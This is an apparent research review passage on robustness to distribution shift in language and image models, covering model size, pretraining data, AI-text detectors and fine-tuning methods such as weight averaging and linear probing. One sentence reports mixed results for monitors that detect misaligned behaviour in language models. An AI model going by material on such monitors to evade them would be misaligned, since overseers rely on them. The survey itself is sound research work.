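- A 2020 paper by Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille studied adversarial training. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), it scaled a ResNet to 638 layers.
- *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that had fooled a ResNet-50.

The text experiments all used natural shifts, such as a change from one kind of review to another. The closest vision equivalent is the remade ImageNet test set, where larger models are hardly more robust than smaller ones with the same ID accuracy. The researchers would have had much less reason to write "unlike in computer vision" if they had been able to compare their results with that finding.

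The text result and ImageNet-C's relative mCE also both concern the generalization gap, while the ImageNet-A result is accuracy on difficult photographs, which can rise because a model is better at everything. Even a smaller gap may only reflect the ordinary trend, as it did for the stronger question-answering systems on Amazon reviews.

The models also weren't comparable. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), the main size comparison on ImageNet-A runs from 50-layer to 152-layer networks. For plain ResNets, that means about 25 million to 60 million parameters, so even the largest is smaller than BERT Base. The image classifiers also typically learned only from labelled ImageNet photographs, while the text models had already learned from billions of words before fine-tuning. If general pretraining already gives text models some of the robustness that image classifiers gain from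 size, making text models larger may help less.

Vision and text may still differ in how model size affects robustness to corruptions. Larger image classifiers often lose less accuracy to noise and blur than their clean accuracy predicts. In text, larger mT5 models were more accurate on misspelled words mostly because they were more accurate on clean text. This comparison is only suggestive, because misspelling a word and blurring a photograph are very different changes.

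### Does distillation make models less robust?

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that distillation can reduce robustness, consistent with results in vision. Their main example was reading comprehension, where DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT Base, lost 10.2 points between CNN and Daily Mail articles, while BERT Base lost 6.6 (before rounding).

But the Daily Mail questions were harder for every BERT model, including those trained on Daily Mail articles. DistilBERT scored only 36.7 on them when trained on Daily Mail and 34.8 when trained on CNN, a drop of 1.9 points. BERT Base dropped by 1.5 points. On the CNN questions, training on Daily Mail instead of CNN lowered DistilBERT's score by 1.1 points and BERT Base's by 1.4. Averaged over the two test sets, both models lost 1.5 points when trained on the other source.

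The other results are mixed. DistilBERT lost 1 to 3 points more than BERT Base on the two NLI shifts. But on unfamiliar restaurant cuisines it averaged 91.6%, compared with 90.5% for BERT Base and 90.9% for BERT Large. The strongest evidence that DistilBERT is less robust comes from HANS, the synthetic NLI test, where it did much worse than BERT on sentence pairs for which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. It was also about two points less accurate on ordinary NLI pairs, which may account for some of that difference.

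The comparison with vision is also inexact. The relevant ImageNet-C results concern CondenseNets, which remove connections from a network instead of training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Both methods reduce the computation needed to run a model, but they may not have the same effect on robustness. Developers who compress a model should test it on unfamiliar text, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, because a small drop in performance on familiar text doesn't guarantee a small drop elsewhere.

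### Question answering at equal in-distribution scores

Awadalla and colleagues had enough models to estimate a trend, so they could better separate robustness from general accuracy. They used SQuAD as the ID dataset and 15 other question-answering datasets as OOD tests, ranging from new Wikipedia passages to medical articles, film plots and English exams from China. They calculated each model's average effective robustness, with fully fine-tuned models as the baseline.

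They compared three types of transformer:

- **Encoder-only** models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, use the words on both sides of each word to interpret it.
- **Decoder-only** models, such as GPT-2, read from left to right and predict the next token.
- **Encoder-decoder** models, such as T5, process the input with one part of the network and generate the output with another.

When the researchers gave all three the same kind of output layer, one that marks where the answer starts and ends, the fine-tuned models followed one trend, with no visible difference between architectures at a given SQuAD score. This agrees with the results for ordinary image classifiers on the remade ImageNet test set. Differences in pretraining data could have hidden a small effect of architecture, but they are unlikely to have cancelled out a large one across so many models.

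To study size, they compared models only within the BERT and GPT-2 families, so that the architecture and pretraining data stayed the same. The number of parameters was not strongly correlated with average effective robustness. Larger models still tended to score higher on the other datasets, because they scored higher on SQuAD.

This result covers a smaller range of model sizes than the full collection, which runs from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. GPT-2's largest version has about 1.5 billion. The 175-billion-parameter model, OPT, was given worked examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned. The study is therefore strong evidence about fine-tuned models of moderate size, but much weaker evidence about very large ones.

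Two of its results hint that size could matter more when a model sees few or no examples from SQuAD. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, which both have over a billion parameters, were unusually robust after fine-tuning on a small number of examples. They were larger than every other model in that comparison, but Awadalla and colleagues could not tell whether size or architecture was responsible. On SearchQA, the quiz-show dataset, most models without fine-tuning were no more robust than fine-tuned ones, but GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and the largest OPT model were more robust.

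The gain from a larger model also depends on the dataset. On DROP, which requires steps such as counting and arithmetic, fine-tuned models' scores rose quickly once their SQuAD F1 passed about 70. On SearchQA, scores rose less with SQuAD performance than on other datasets. An average over 15 datasets can hide such differences, though the researchers saw similar patterns on most of them.

Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the overall result. When the team fine-tuned RoBERTa Large six times, varying the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer, its average effective robustness barely changed. This is reassuring because results on HANS varied widely between runs.

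### The effect of size depends on the task

Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to three tasks and 14 datasets, and tested one reason why larger models might be more robust. A larger pretrained model needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given ID accuracy, so it has less opportunity to learn the quirks of those examples. If this makes it more robust, it should do better on unfamiliar text than a smaller model with the same ID accuracy.

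They used five versions of BERT with the same basic design.

| Model | Layers | Width (numbers per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 128 |
| Small | 4 | 512 |
| Medium | 8 | 512 |
| Base | 12 | 768 |
| Large | 24 | 1,024 |

Models of different sizes rarely have the same ID accuracy, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on training sets of many sizes and interpolated between the results. For example, if a model scores 78% ID and 60% OOD after training on one subset, and 80% ID and 63% OOD after training on a larger one, its estimated OOD accuracy at 79% ID is 61.5%. Researchers can compare that estimate with another model's OOD accuracy at 79% ID. They also chose training settings separately for each model and subset, so that a poor choice of settings would not look like an effect of size.

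Larger models needed fewer examples on every task, but this made them more robust on average only in sentiment analysis. In NLI and extractive question answering, models of different sizes had almost the same average OOD score at equal ID scores. The question-answering result agrees with that of Awadalla and colleagues. Even in sentiment analysis, moving from BERT Base to BERT Large brought no benefit until ID accuracy reached about 92%.

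The direction of the shift also mattered. Among models trained on long IMDb film reviews, larger ones were more robust on average when tested on short film reviews and Amazon reviews. Among models trained on the short reviews of SST-2 and tested on IMDb, larger ones were less robust. Their accuracy on short reviews increased with size, but their accuracy on long ones did not increase as much.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to length. SST-2 examples are single sentences, while IMDb reviews are paragraphs, and a larger model is not necessarily better at handling texts longer than those it was fine-tuned on. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate length from other differences between professional and amateur reviews. One way to check would be to test the same models on shortened IMDb reviews.

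Hendrycks and colleagues used this same shift for their graph of model size. BERT Base had 11.3 right answers for each wrong one on short reviews and 7.0 on long ones, a drop of 38%. BERT Large went from 14.6 to 7.5, a drop of 48%. So the larger model lost more on this shift, even by a measure that accounts for its higher accuracy. But the shift seems to be an unfavourable case for large models and a poor basis for a general statement about text.

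### Models with billions of parameters

Later experiments cover larger models, though some experiments measure different things. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. They collected the training and test combinations from 177 research papers published between 2020 and 2022, and kept 101 that involved widely used training sets.

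For 14 combinations with an OOD test set, at least one model scored over 90% on familiar data and lost no more than 3 points on unfamiliar data. In most of these cases, a small model was enough. Such tests can no longer show much about the benefits of larger models, because there is almost no drop in score left to reduce.

Reading comprehension on unfamiliar data was still difficult, even for fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters. No model that scored above 90 F1 on familiar data had a similar score on unfamiliar data. Among models that scored at least 85 on familiar data, the best score on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, was 66.5, which was 26.4 points below the same model's score on familiar data.

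Gupta and colleagues found that size helped more on CheckList, a collection of simple test cases for particular skills, such as understanding negation. The models trained to recognize duplicate questions all scored above 89% on the standard test, but their CheckList accuracy varied widely, down to 51% for the smallest OPT model. Larger models generally did better on CheckList, which suggests that size can improve skills that ordinary ID accuracy hardly reflects.

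The improvement was irregular, however. On several skills, accuracy fell by 10% from one model size to the next, and within each family the average levelled off well short of a perfect score. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, did no better than T5 with 11 billion. CheckList cases are artificial, so these results are consistent with size having a weaker effect on natural shifts.

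The closest recent equivalent of the large vision studies concerns pretraining itself. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analysed more than 6,000 saved versions of language models, from different models and stages of training. They used loss instead of accuracy, so lower values are better. If Lₓ and Lᵧ are a model's losses on two datasets, their relationship was approximately

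Lᵧ = K · (Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + Eᵧ,

where Eₓ and Eᵧ are the lowest losses attainable with the given pretraining data, and K and κ are fitted to the results. This curve plays the same role as the line for image classifiers, so the important changes are those that shift the curve instead of moving a model along it.

The team varied one feature at a time and measured the area between the resulting curves. Changing the model's size or architecture gave an area of 0.02, while changing the pretraining data gave 0.22. The architectures included Llama, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which uses a continually updated internal state instead of self-attention. These two differ far more in design than BERT and GPT-2 do.

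The architectures differ only slightly in individual results. After training on the same amount of educational web text, a Llama and a Mamba model of nearly equal size both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from the same source. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, Llama's loss was 3.89 and Mamba's was 4.02. On question-answering and reasoning tasks, Mamba's average loss was lower, at 3.88 compared with Llama's 4.04. Changing the training data made a larger difference, as both architectures had a loss of 2.75 on The Pile when they were trained on it.

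These results extend the vision pattern to language models without task-specific fine-tuning. But the models in the controlled test of size had only about 60 million to 420 million parameters. The study also included downloaded models with up to 20 billion, mainly to compare data, tokenizers and architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think an effect is unlikely at larger sizes, but this is an extrapolation from their results, though a reasonable one. A lower loss also doesn't always mean more correct answers. One Mamba model's loss on a set of difficult science questions followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

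*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect larger models to be more robust. It derives a bound that links the robustness of in-context learning to a model's capacity and the number of examples. The bound covers adversarial shifts within a set distance of the original distribution. A guarantee against the worst such shift does not necessarily predict how well a model will do when the data simply comes from a different source, so the theory is compatible with the weak effects of model size in the experiments.

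The most realistic recent test used questions that people had asked chatbots. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on prompts from one period, group of users or region, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answer was better than that of a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the test setting. The table shows how often the model trained on prompts from a different setting lost, with ties counted separately.

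| Shift | Llama3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 43.9 | 44.1 | 45.1 |
| Different user group | 84.7 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| Different region | 87.8 | 88.5 | 88.3 |

Doubling the size of Qwen did not reduce the disadvantage of training on the wrong prompts. The comparisons measure how often a model's answers lost, not how much worse they were, and a model can lose most comparisons by a small margin. The larger Qwen may also have given better answers than the smaller one in every setting, since each was compared only with a copy of its own size.

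The losses across user groups are surprisingly high, and the shift may not be the only cause. By Seegmiller and Preum's main measure, prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between periods, yet the loss rate was about twice as high. This could be partly because both competing models in the experiments on time were trained on prompts from overlapping periods, whereas the models for different user groups were trained on separate sets of users. The similar results for the two Qwen models are more informative than the loss rates, and they give a developer little reason to expect that a model twice as large will make up for fine-tuning data from the wrong users.

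## Does more, or more varied, training data make text models more robust?

Pretraining on more text makes language models more robust on some tasks but not on others. Extra labelled datasets also have mixed effects, and help most when they resemble the text the model will later process. Few experiments vary the amount and variety of data separately, so it is often unclear which caused an improvement.

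### RoBERTa and BERT Large

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose 2020 study found no benefit from larger models, observed that RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large and inferred that pretraining on larger and more diverse datasets can help. The comparison seems reasonable because the two models have nearly the same size and design. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, while RoBERTa was trained on about ten times as much text, including news and web pages.

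But RoBERTa also differs from BERT in how it was trained. It was trained for longer, on larger batches and with a larger vocabulary of tokens. It was not trained on one of BERT's two tasks, judging whether one passage follows another. In the remaining task, filling in hidden words, the choice of hidden words varied each time a passage came up. Any of these changes could affect robustness. The amount and variety of the text also increased together, so comparing the two models could not separate their effects even if nothing else had changed.

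RoBERTa's advantage is also smaller than the raw gaps suggest. When the models were trained on long film reviews and tested on short ones, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by one point less than BERT Large's, but it started higher. RoBERTa's ratio of right to wrong answers fell to 61% of its original value and BERT Large's fell to 59%, so the two were almost equally robust by this measure. The shift from photo captions to video captions supports the claim better, since BERT Large lost 2.3 points and RoBERTa lost none.

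BERT was more robust than models built on GloVe word vectors, even though the vectors were trained on far more text. This is weak evidence against the value of more data, because only the vectors in those models were pretrained. More text could improve the vectors, but it couldn't teach the rest of the network how words combine in a sentence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the text and the method of learning from unlabelled data may also matter, but their experiments don't test either one separately.

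### One model and three amounts of text

In a more controlled test, Liu and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa Base pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. They made the comparison at equal in-distribution scores, as they had with BERT models of different sizes.

More pretraining text raised average robustness in NLI and sentiment analysis. In extractive question answering, it made no significant difference to robustness on average. One exception was BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, on which models with more pretraining were more robust. A plausible reason is that 10 million tokens of general text contain very few biomedical terms, but the experiment doesn't test this. Question-answering models with more pretraining also needed fewer labelled examples to reach a given score on SQuAD.

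The average for question answering may also hide gains of this kind. Four of the seven unfamiliar test sets are the SQuAD replications, where most models stay close to the usual trend. If every test set counts equally, BioASQ contributes only a seventh of the average.

The gains in NLI and sentiment analysis fit the vision experiments in which pretraining on more ImageNet photographs made networks more robust on wildlife photographs from new cameras. But the largest pretraining set here, 1 billion tokens, is about a third the size of BERT's. The experiment shows the effect of going from very little pretraining to a modest amount, and the benefit of more data might be smaller for models already trained on trillions of tokens.

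### More question-answering datasets

Developers can also add labelled data for the task itself. In the MRQA 2019 shared task, a question-answering competition, teams trained systems on six datasets, including SQuAD, and the organizers tested them on twelve others. These differ from the training data in many ways at once, such as who wrote the questions and how. Miller and colleagues therefore ran some of the systems on their own SQuAD-style test sets, where only the source of the passages changes.

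The best of these systems, Delphi, scored well above the SQuAD trend on Reddit and Amazon text. The table compares its F1 scores with those of people and three systems from the SQuAD leaderboard.

| System | SQuAD | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Delphi | 94.7 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.2 | 92.1 |

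SpanBERT is the most useful comparison because its SQuAD score is almost the same as Delphi's. Delphi scored 2.6 points higher than SpanBERT on Reddit and 2.9 higher on Amazon, which is nearly two-fifths of the gap between SpanBERT's scores and those of people. Delphi came even closer to people on exact match, scoring 77.9 on Reddit compared with the human average of 80.6.

However, many other MRQA systems were no more robust, or only slightly more robust, than systems trained on SQuAD alone. The competition gave every team the same six datasets, so the data alone cannot explain why Delphi rose above the trend and others did not. Delphi's design or training method must have mattered too, perhaps by making better use of the extra examples. Miller and colleagues leave open when and why additional data help.

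Extra datasets helped much more in the experiment by Gokhale and colleagues, and the test sets may explain the difference. Their test sets had new kinds of questions as well as new passages, so training on several styles of question probably helped. The Reddit and Amazon questions have the same style as SQuAD's, and a model that already handles that style has less to gain from seeing others.

### Pooling sources to detect AI-written text

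Results for pooling were less favourable in a recent study of a different task. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell whether a person or a language model had written a text. They used four benchmarks: IntelLabs (peer reviews), MAGE (ten kinds of text and 27 language models), FAID (student theses and paper abstracts) and MIRAGE (five kinds of text and 17 language models). They trained detectors on three benchmarks together and tested them on the fourth.

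The main metric, AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a random machine-written text a higher "machine" score than a random human-written one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the best of three ways of pooling the data.

| Test benchmark | Trained on the same benchmark | Best detector trained on one other benchmark | Trained on the other three |
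|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MAGE | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.610 |
| FAID | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 0.828 | 0.868 |

The pooled detector did very well on peer reviews, but one single-source detector was already almost perfect on them. On MAGE, the pooled detector was not much better than guessing. OpenAI's 2019 detector, built to recognize text from GPT-2, scored 0.725 on MAGE without this training, which Shen and colleagues attribute to MAGE including text from models of the same era. On FAID, adding two more sources to the best one made the result clearly worse, much as mixing image sources in vision diluted the benefit of the most useful one.

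The third column is a demanding comparison, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which single source would transfer best. The three single-source detectors average 0.78 over the four tests, and the best pooled detector averages 0.83. But the pooled detector uses the large version of RoBERTa, while two of the four single-source detectors use the smaller one. Pooling the data in the same way with the smaller version gave an average of only 0.79, so much of the apparent gain from pooling may come from the larger model.

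More varied data also transferred worse in one direct comparison. Two of the single-source detectors use the same large RoBERTa, but one was trained on MAGE, a collection of 437,000 texts, and the other on just 500 human texts from MIRAGE, each paired with a version that GPT-3.5 had polished. The detector trained on the 500 pairs scored 0.995 on peer reviews and 0.920 on FAID, while the one trained on MAGE scored 0.931 and 0.718. The pairing may be the reason, because both texts in a pair have the same subject and the detector can only tell them apart by their wording. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the result is a good reason to doubt that a dataset's size or variety reliably indicates its value.

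Training a detector of machine-written text on nine kinds of text did not make it reliable on a tenth. The researchers trained it on nine of the ten kinds in MAGE, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each kind. When wrongly flagging 1% of human-written texts, the detector caught 80% of machine-written ones if all ten kinds were in the training data, but an average of 59% on the kind left out. When that kind was the news dataset XSum, it caught only 27%.

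Data from the new source helped far more. A detector trained on FAID's academic texts sorted essays from an English exam into human, machine and mixed with 72.7% accuracy. Further fine-tuning on a separate set of those essays raised its accuracy to 91.5%. This isn't evidence of better generalization, because the exam essays were then in-distribution. But if a developer knows where the system will be used, collecting examples from there is a better use of effort than adding another unrelated benchmark.

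*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) also reports mixed results. More diverse training data helped classifiers catch misaligned behaviour on some unfamiliar datasets, but had little effect or a negative effect on others.

### What changes the trend in pretraining?

The strongest evidence that the choice of data matters comes from the loss curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose models had no fine-tuning. Besides size and architecture, they varied:

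- the pretraining data, which were FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), C4 (general web pages) or The Pile (a mixture of many sources)
- the tokenizer
- the context length, or how much text the model processes at once, from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens
- the optimizer settings, including the learning rate.

Only changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect, and changing the context length or optimizer settings had almost no effect. Training on more tokens from the same collection moved a model along its curve, just as training on more ImageNet photographs moves a classifier along the usual trend. Removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted the curve slightly, even though it added no new text.

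The effect is easy to see in three Llama models, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. The table shows their losses, where lower is better. The last three columns show losses on multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and MMLU covers school and university subjects.

| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
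|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 2.24 |

The C4 and Pile models have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, which neither was trained on, but the C4 model does better on HellaSwag and PIQA, and the Pile model does better on MMLU. As with image classifiers, the best training source depends on the test. Variety alone is again a poor predictor of performance. The Pile model had a lower average loss than the FineWeb-Edu model on five collections of general text (3.41 against 3.58), but a higher average loss on the multiple-choice tests (4.68 against 4.04).

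The parallel with vision is not exact, because the study has no matched pairs of ID and OOD test sets. It compares general text with test questions, which differ in form as well as source. Its plots usually use FineWeb-Edu as the reference, which is in-distribution for only one of the three kinds of model. The choice of reference affected conclusions about CLIP, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that their conclusions stayed the same when they used a different one.

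Features other than data may also matter. Some downloaded models lay noticeably off the curve formed by the team's own models with the same data and architecture. The downloaded models, unlike the team's, used the same weights to read tokens and to predict them. The team suspects this caused the discrepancy but did not test it. The team also cites a 2024 study in which gradually adding layers during training changed how loss related to accuracy.

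### Why lower loss may not mean higher accuracy

These results concern loss, while most users care about correct answers. On a multiple-choice test, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer only. For an answer of one token with probability p, that loss is

L = −ln p.

Accuracy, unlike loss, depends on whether the correct answer is more probable than every wrong one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and the most probable wrong answer 0.5%. With more training, these rise to 5% and 6%, perhaps because the model has learned what answers to such questions usually look like. The loss falls from 4.6 to 3.0, a large improvement, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

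Accuracy can also stay the same while loss improves, since a better probability affects accuracy only when it changes which answer the model ranks first. This makes accuracy a noisier measure, which is one reason the researchers preferred loss. It also means a smooth curve relating two losses doesn't guarantee a smooth relationship between loss and accuracy.

Studies differ on how predictably task performance changes with scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear trend from pretraining loss in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found a more regular pattern by predicting accuracy directly from training compute.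 When the ratio of training tokens to parameters was fixed, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law. The two findings are compatible because the second study uses compute instead of loss to predict accuracy and fixes a ratio that often varies between experiments.

Training data may still determine the trend in accuracy, even where that trend is irregular. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same mixture of pretraining data and equal loss have similar capabilities across a wide variety of tasks, even when they differ in size or architecture. But it finds that a lower loss doesn't always bring better performance on a task. A developer choosing between two pretraining datasets should therefore compare accuracy on the intended tasks, because the dataset that gives a lower loss on general text could be the worse one for those tasks.

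## Does the way a model is adapted to a task change its robustness?

Fine-tuning usually improves a model's in-distribution accuracy more than its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and in CLIP it can lower OOD accuracy. Vision researchers have two simple remedies that undo much of this damage, but there is no convincing evidence that either works on text. Language models prompted without fine-tuning often look more robust than fine-tuned ones, partly because they score lower on in-distribution data.

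### What fine-tuning does to CLIP

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet in two ways. In one, they trained only the last layer, which turns an image's vector into a score for each category, and in the other they trained all the weights. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is the average over the four shifts shown and ImageNet-Sketch.

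| CLIP model | ImageNet | Remade test set | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Zero-shot and fine-tuned weights averaged | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

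Fine-tuning all the layers raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy under the shifts by 4.8 points. Effective robustness fell by even more, because the ordinary trend predicts that accuracy under shift rises with ImageNet accuracy. Among the shifted test sets, accuracy rose only on the remade test set, whose photographs are the most like ImageNet's.

ImageNet accuracy barely reflects this damage. The team fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model twice for the same number of passes through the data, changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A tenfold difference in learning rate changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but changed accuracy under the shifts by as much as 8 points. A developer who chose the settings by ImageNet accuracy alone could easily pick the less robust model.

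### Averaging the weights

The last row of the table shows the team's remedy, which they call WiSE-FT. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning, the new model has the weights

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5, a plain average, when nothing is known about the data to come. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either of the originals.

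The success of weight averaging is surprising because averaging two networks that started from different random values usually gives a network no better than guessing. The fine-tuned CLIP model, however, started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Picking one of the two models at random for each image would give 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% under the shifts. The averaged model beats both figures by more than 5 points.

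It is easiest to see why averaging the weights helps when the fine-tuned and zero-shot models differ only in the last layer, because it is then the same as averaging their scores for each category. The two models make different mistakes, and each is more confident on the data it handles better. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a painting of a banana a score of 2 for "banana" and 3 for "lemon", while the zero-shot model gives it 9 and 4. The averages are 5.5 and 3.5, so the combined answer is "banana", matching the more confident model. When all the layers differ, this reasoning no longer strictly applies, and Wortsman and colleagues leave the full explanation open.

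Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights also raised accuracy on six other shifts, including satellite images, wildlife photographs and video frames. The gains over ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 1.7 to 23.2 points, while in-distribution accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. *Model soups* (2022) averaged several CLIP models fine-tuned with different settings. These averages did better than any mixture of the zero-shot model and a single fine-tuned one, and adding the zero-shot weights to them improved them further.

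The averaged model loses some of the zero-shot model's effective robustness. It is 10.2 points more accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet but only 3.5 points more accurate under the shifts. If the ordinary trend had a slope of one on the logit scale, a gain that large on ImageNet would have raised accuracy under the shifts to about 85%, not 76.9%. The averaged model is still the better choice for someone who just wants correct answers, because it is more accurate on both kinds of data.

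### Training the last layer first

The second remedy comes from a theory of why fine-tuning harms robustness. Fine-tuning often begins by adding a new last layer with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) argues that the earlier layers then change to make up for this layer's initial errors. These changes mostly affect the features (the numbers that the earlier layers compute) of inputs similar to the training data. The last layer adjusts to the changed features, so it makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, whose features have changed less.

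In a small example of how this can happen, each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained part of the model computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the last layer multiplies it by v. x₂ is zero in every training example.

1. If only the last layer learns, v becomes 1 and the model is right for every input.
2. If everything learns at once from v = 0, training changes v and b₁ but never b₂, because x₂ is always zero. It ends when v × b₁ = 1. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, which gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The model's output is then x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is perfect on the training data and wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero.
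3. If the last layer learns first and everything learns afterwards, v is already 1 when the second stage begins. There are no errors left to correct, so b₁ stays at 1.

The third procedure is Kumar and colleagues' remedy. They tested it on ten shifts with CLIP and other pretrained image networks.

| What the training changed | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1 | 59.3 |
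| Last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7 | 68.9 |

One dataset accounts for a good part of the difference between the first two rows. Networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings scored 55.5% with full fine-tuning and 79.7% with only the last layer trained. Without this dataset, the advantage of training only the last layer falls from 6.9 to 5.0 points.

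The theory also predicts that full fine-tuning should do better than training only the last layer when the shift is small or the pretrained features are poor. Both predictions held in experiments. On a remade CIFAR-10 test set, where the shift is small, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and training only the last layer scored 82.7%. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning scored 71% on unfamiliar types of animals, compared with 66% for training only the last layer.

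Direct measurements support the proposed mechanism less strongly. Full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar animal images about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones, a modest difference in the predicted direction. Training the last layer first reduced both movements to less than a tenth of their size. Overtraining doesn't seem to be the main problem, because full fine-tuning still trailed training only the last layer (61.3% against 67.1%) when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by OOD accuracy.

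Training the last layer first can still leave a model less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on images very unlike ImageNet's. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports results for a smaller CLIP model on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Accuracy was 77.6% zero-shot, 64.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 72.9% when the last layer was trained first. Training the last layer first therefore recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy, and it gave an ImageNet accuracy 13 points higher than the zero-shot model's.

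### Do these remedies work on text?

Wortsman and colleagues expected weight averaging to help language models too, but tested only image classifiers. One obstacle is that the method needs a model with zero-shot abilities, as *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) notes. BERT with a new, randomly initialized last layer has none, so it isn't a useful starting model to average with the fine-tuned one.

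*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) gets around this for image networks without zero-shot abilities by averaging two trained versions, one with only the last layer trained and one with the last layer trained first and the rest afterwards. The same should be possible with BERT. Large language models that can already do a task from a prompt don't need the workaround.

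Direct tests on text are scarce. *Cordyceps@LT-EDI* (2023) describes a related form of weight averaging in classifiers that detect homophobic and transphobic comments in several languages. It plots validation scores within each language against the mixing weight, so it doesn't show how the classifiers would do on comments from a new source. Hewitt and colleagues studied a similar trade-off in text generation, according to Wortsman and colleagues, but they combined the models' outputs instead of their weights.

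Training the last layer first has had a proper test on text, with a disappointing result. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, trained RoBERTa Base on 3,000 Amazon reviews and tested it on the three unfamiliar sentiment datasets in BOSS. One of these is DynaSent, whose sentences were chosen or written to be hard for sentiment classifiers. They also tried LoRA, which leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns a small correction to it:

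W = W₀ + BA.

B and A are narrow matrices with few entries. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, if B and A have a width of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

| What the training changed | Amazon reviews (ID) | DynaSent | Tweets | Short film reviews | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| All layers | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 | 56.4 |
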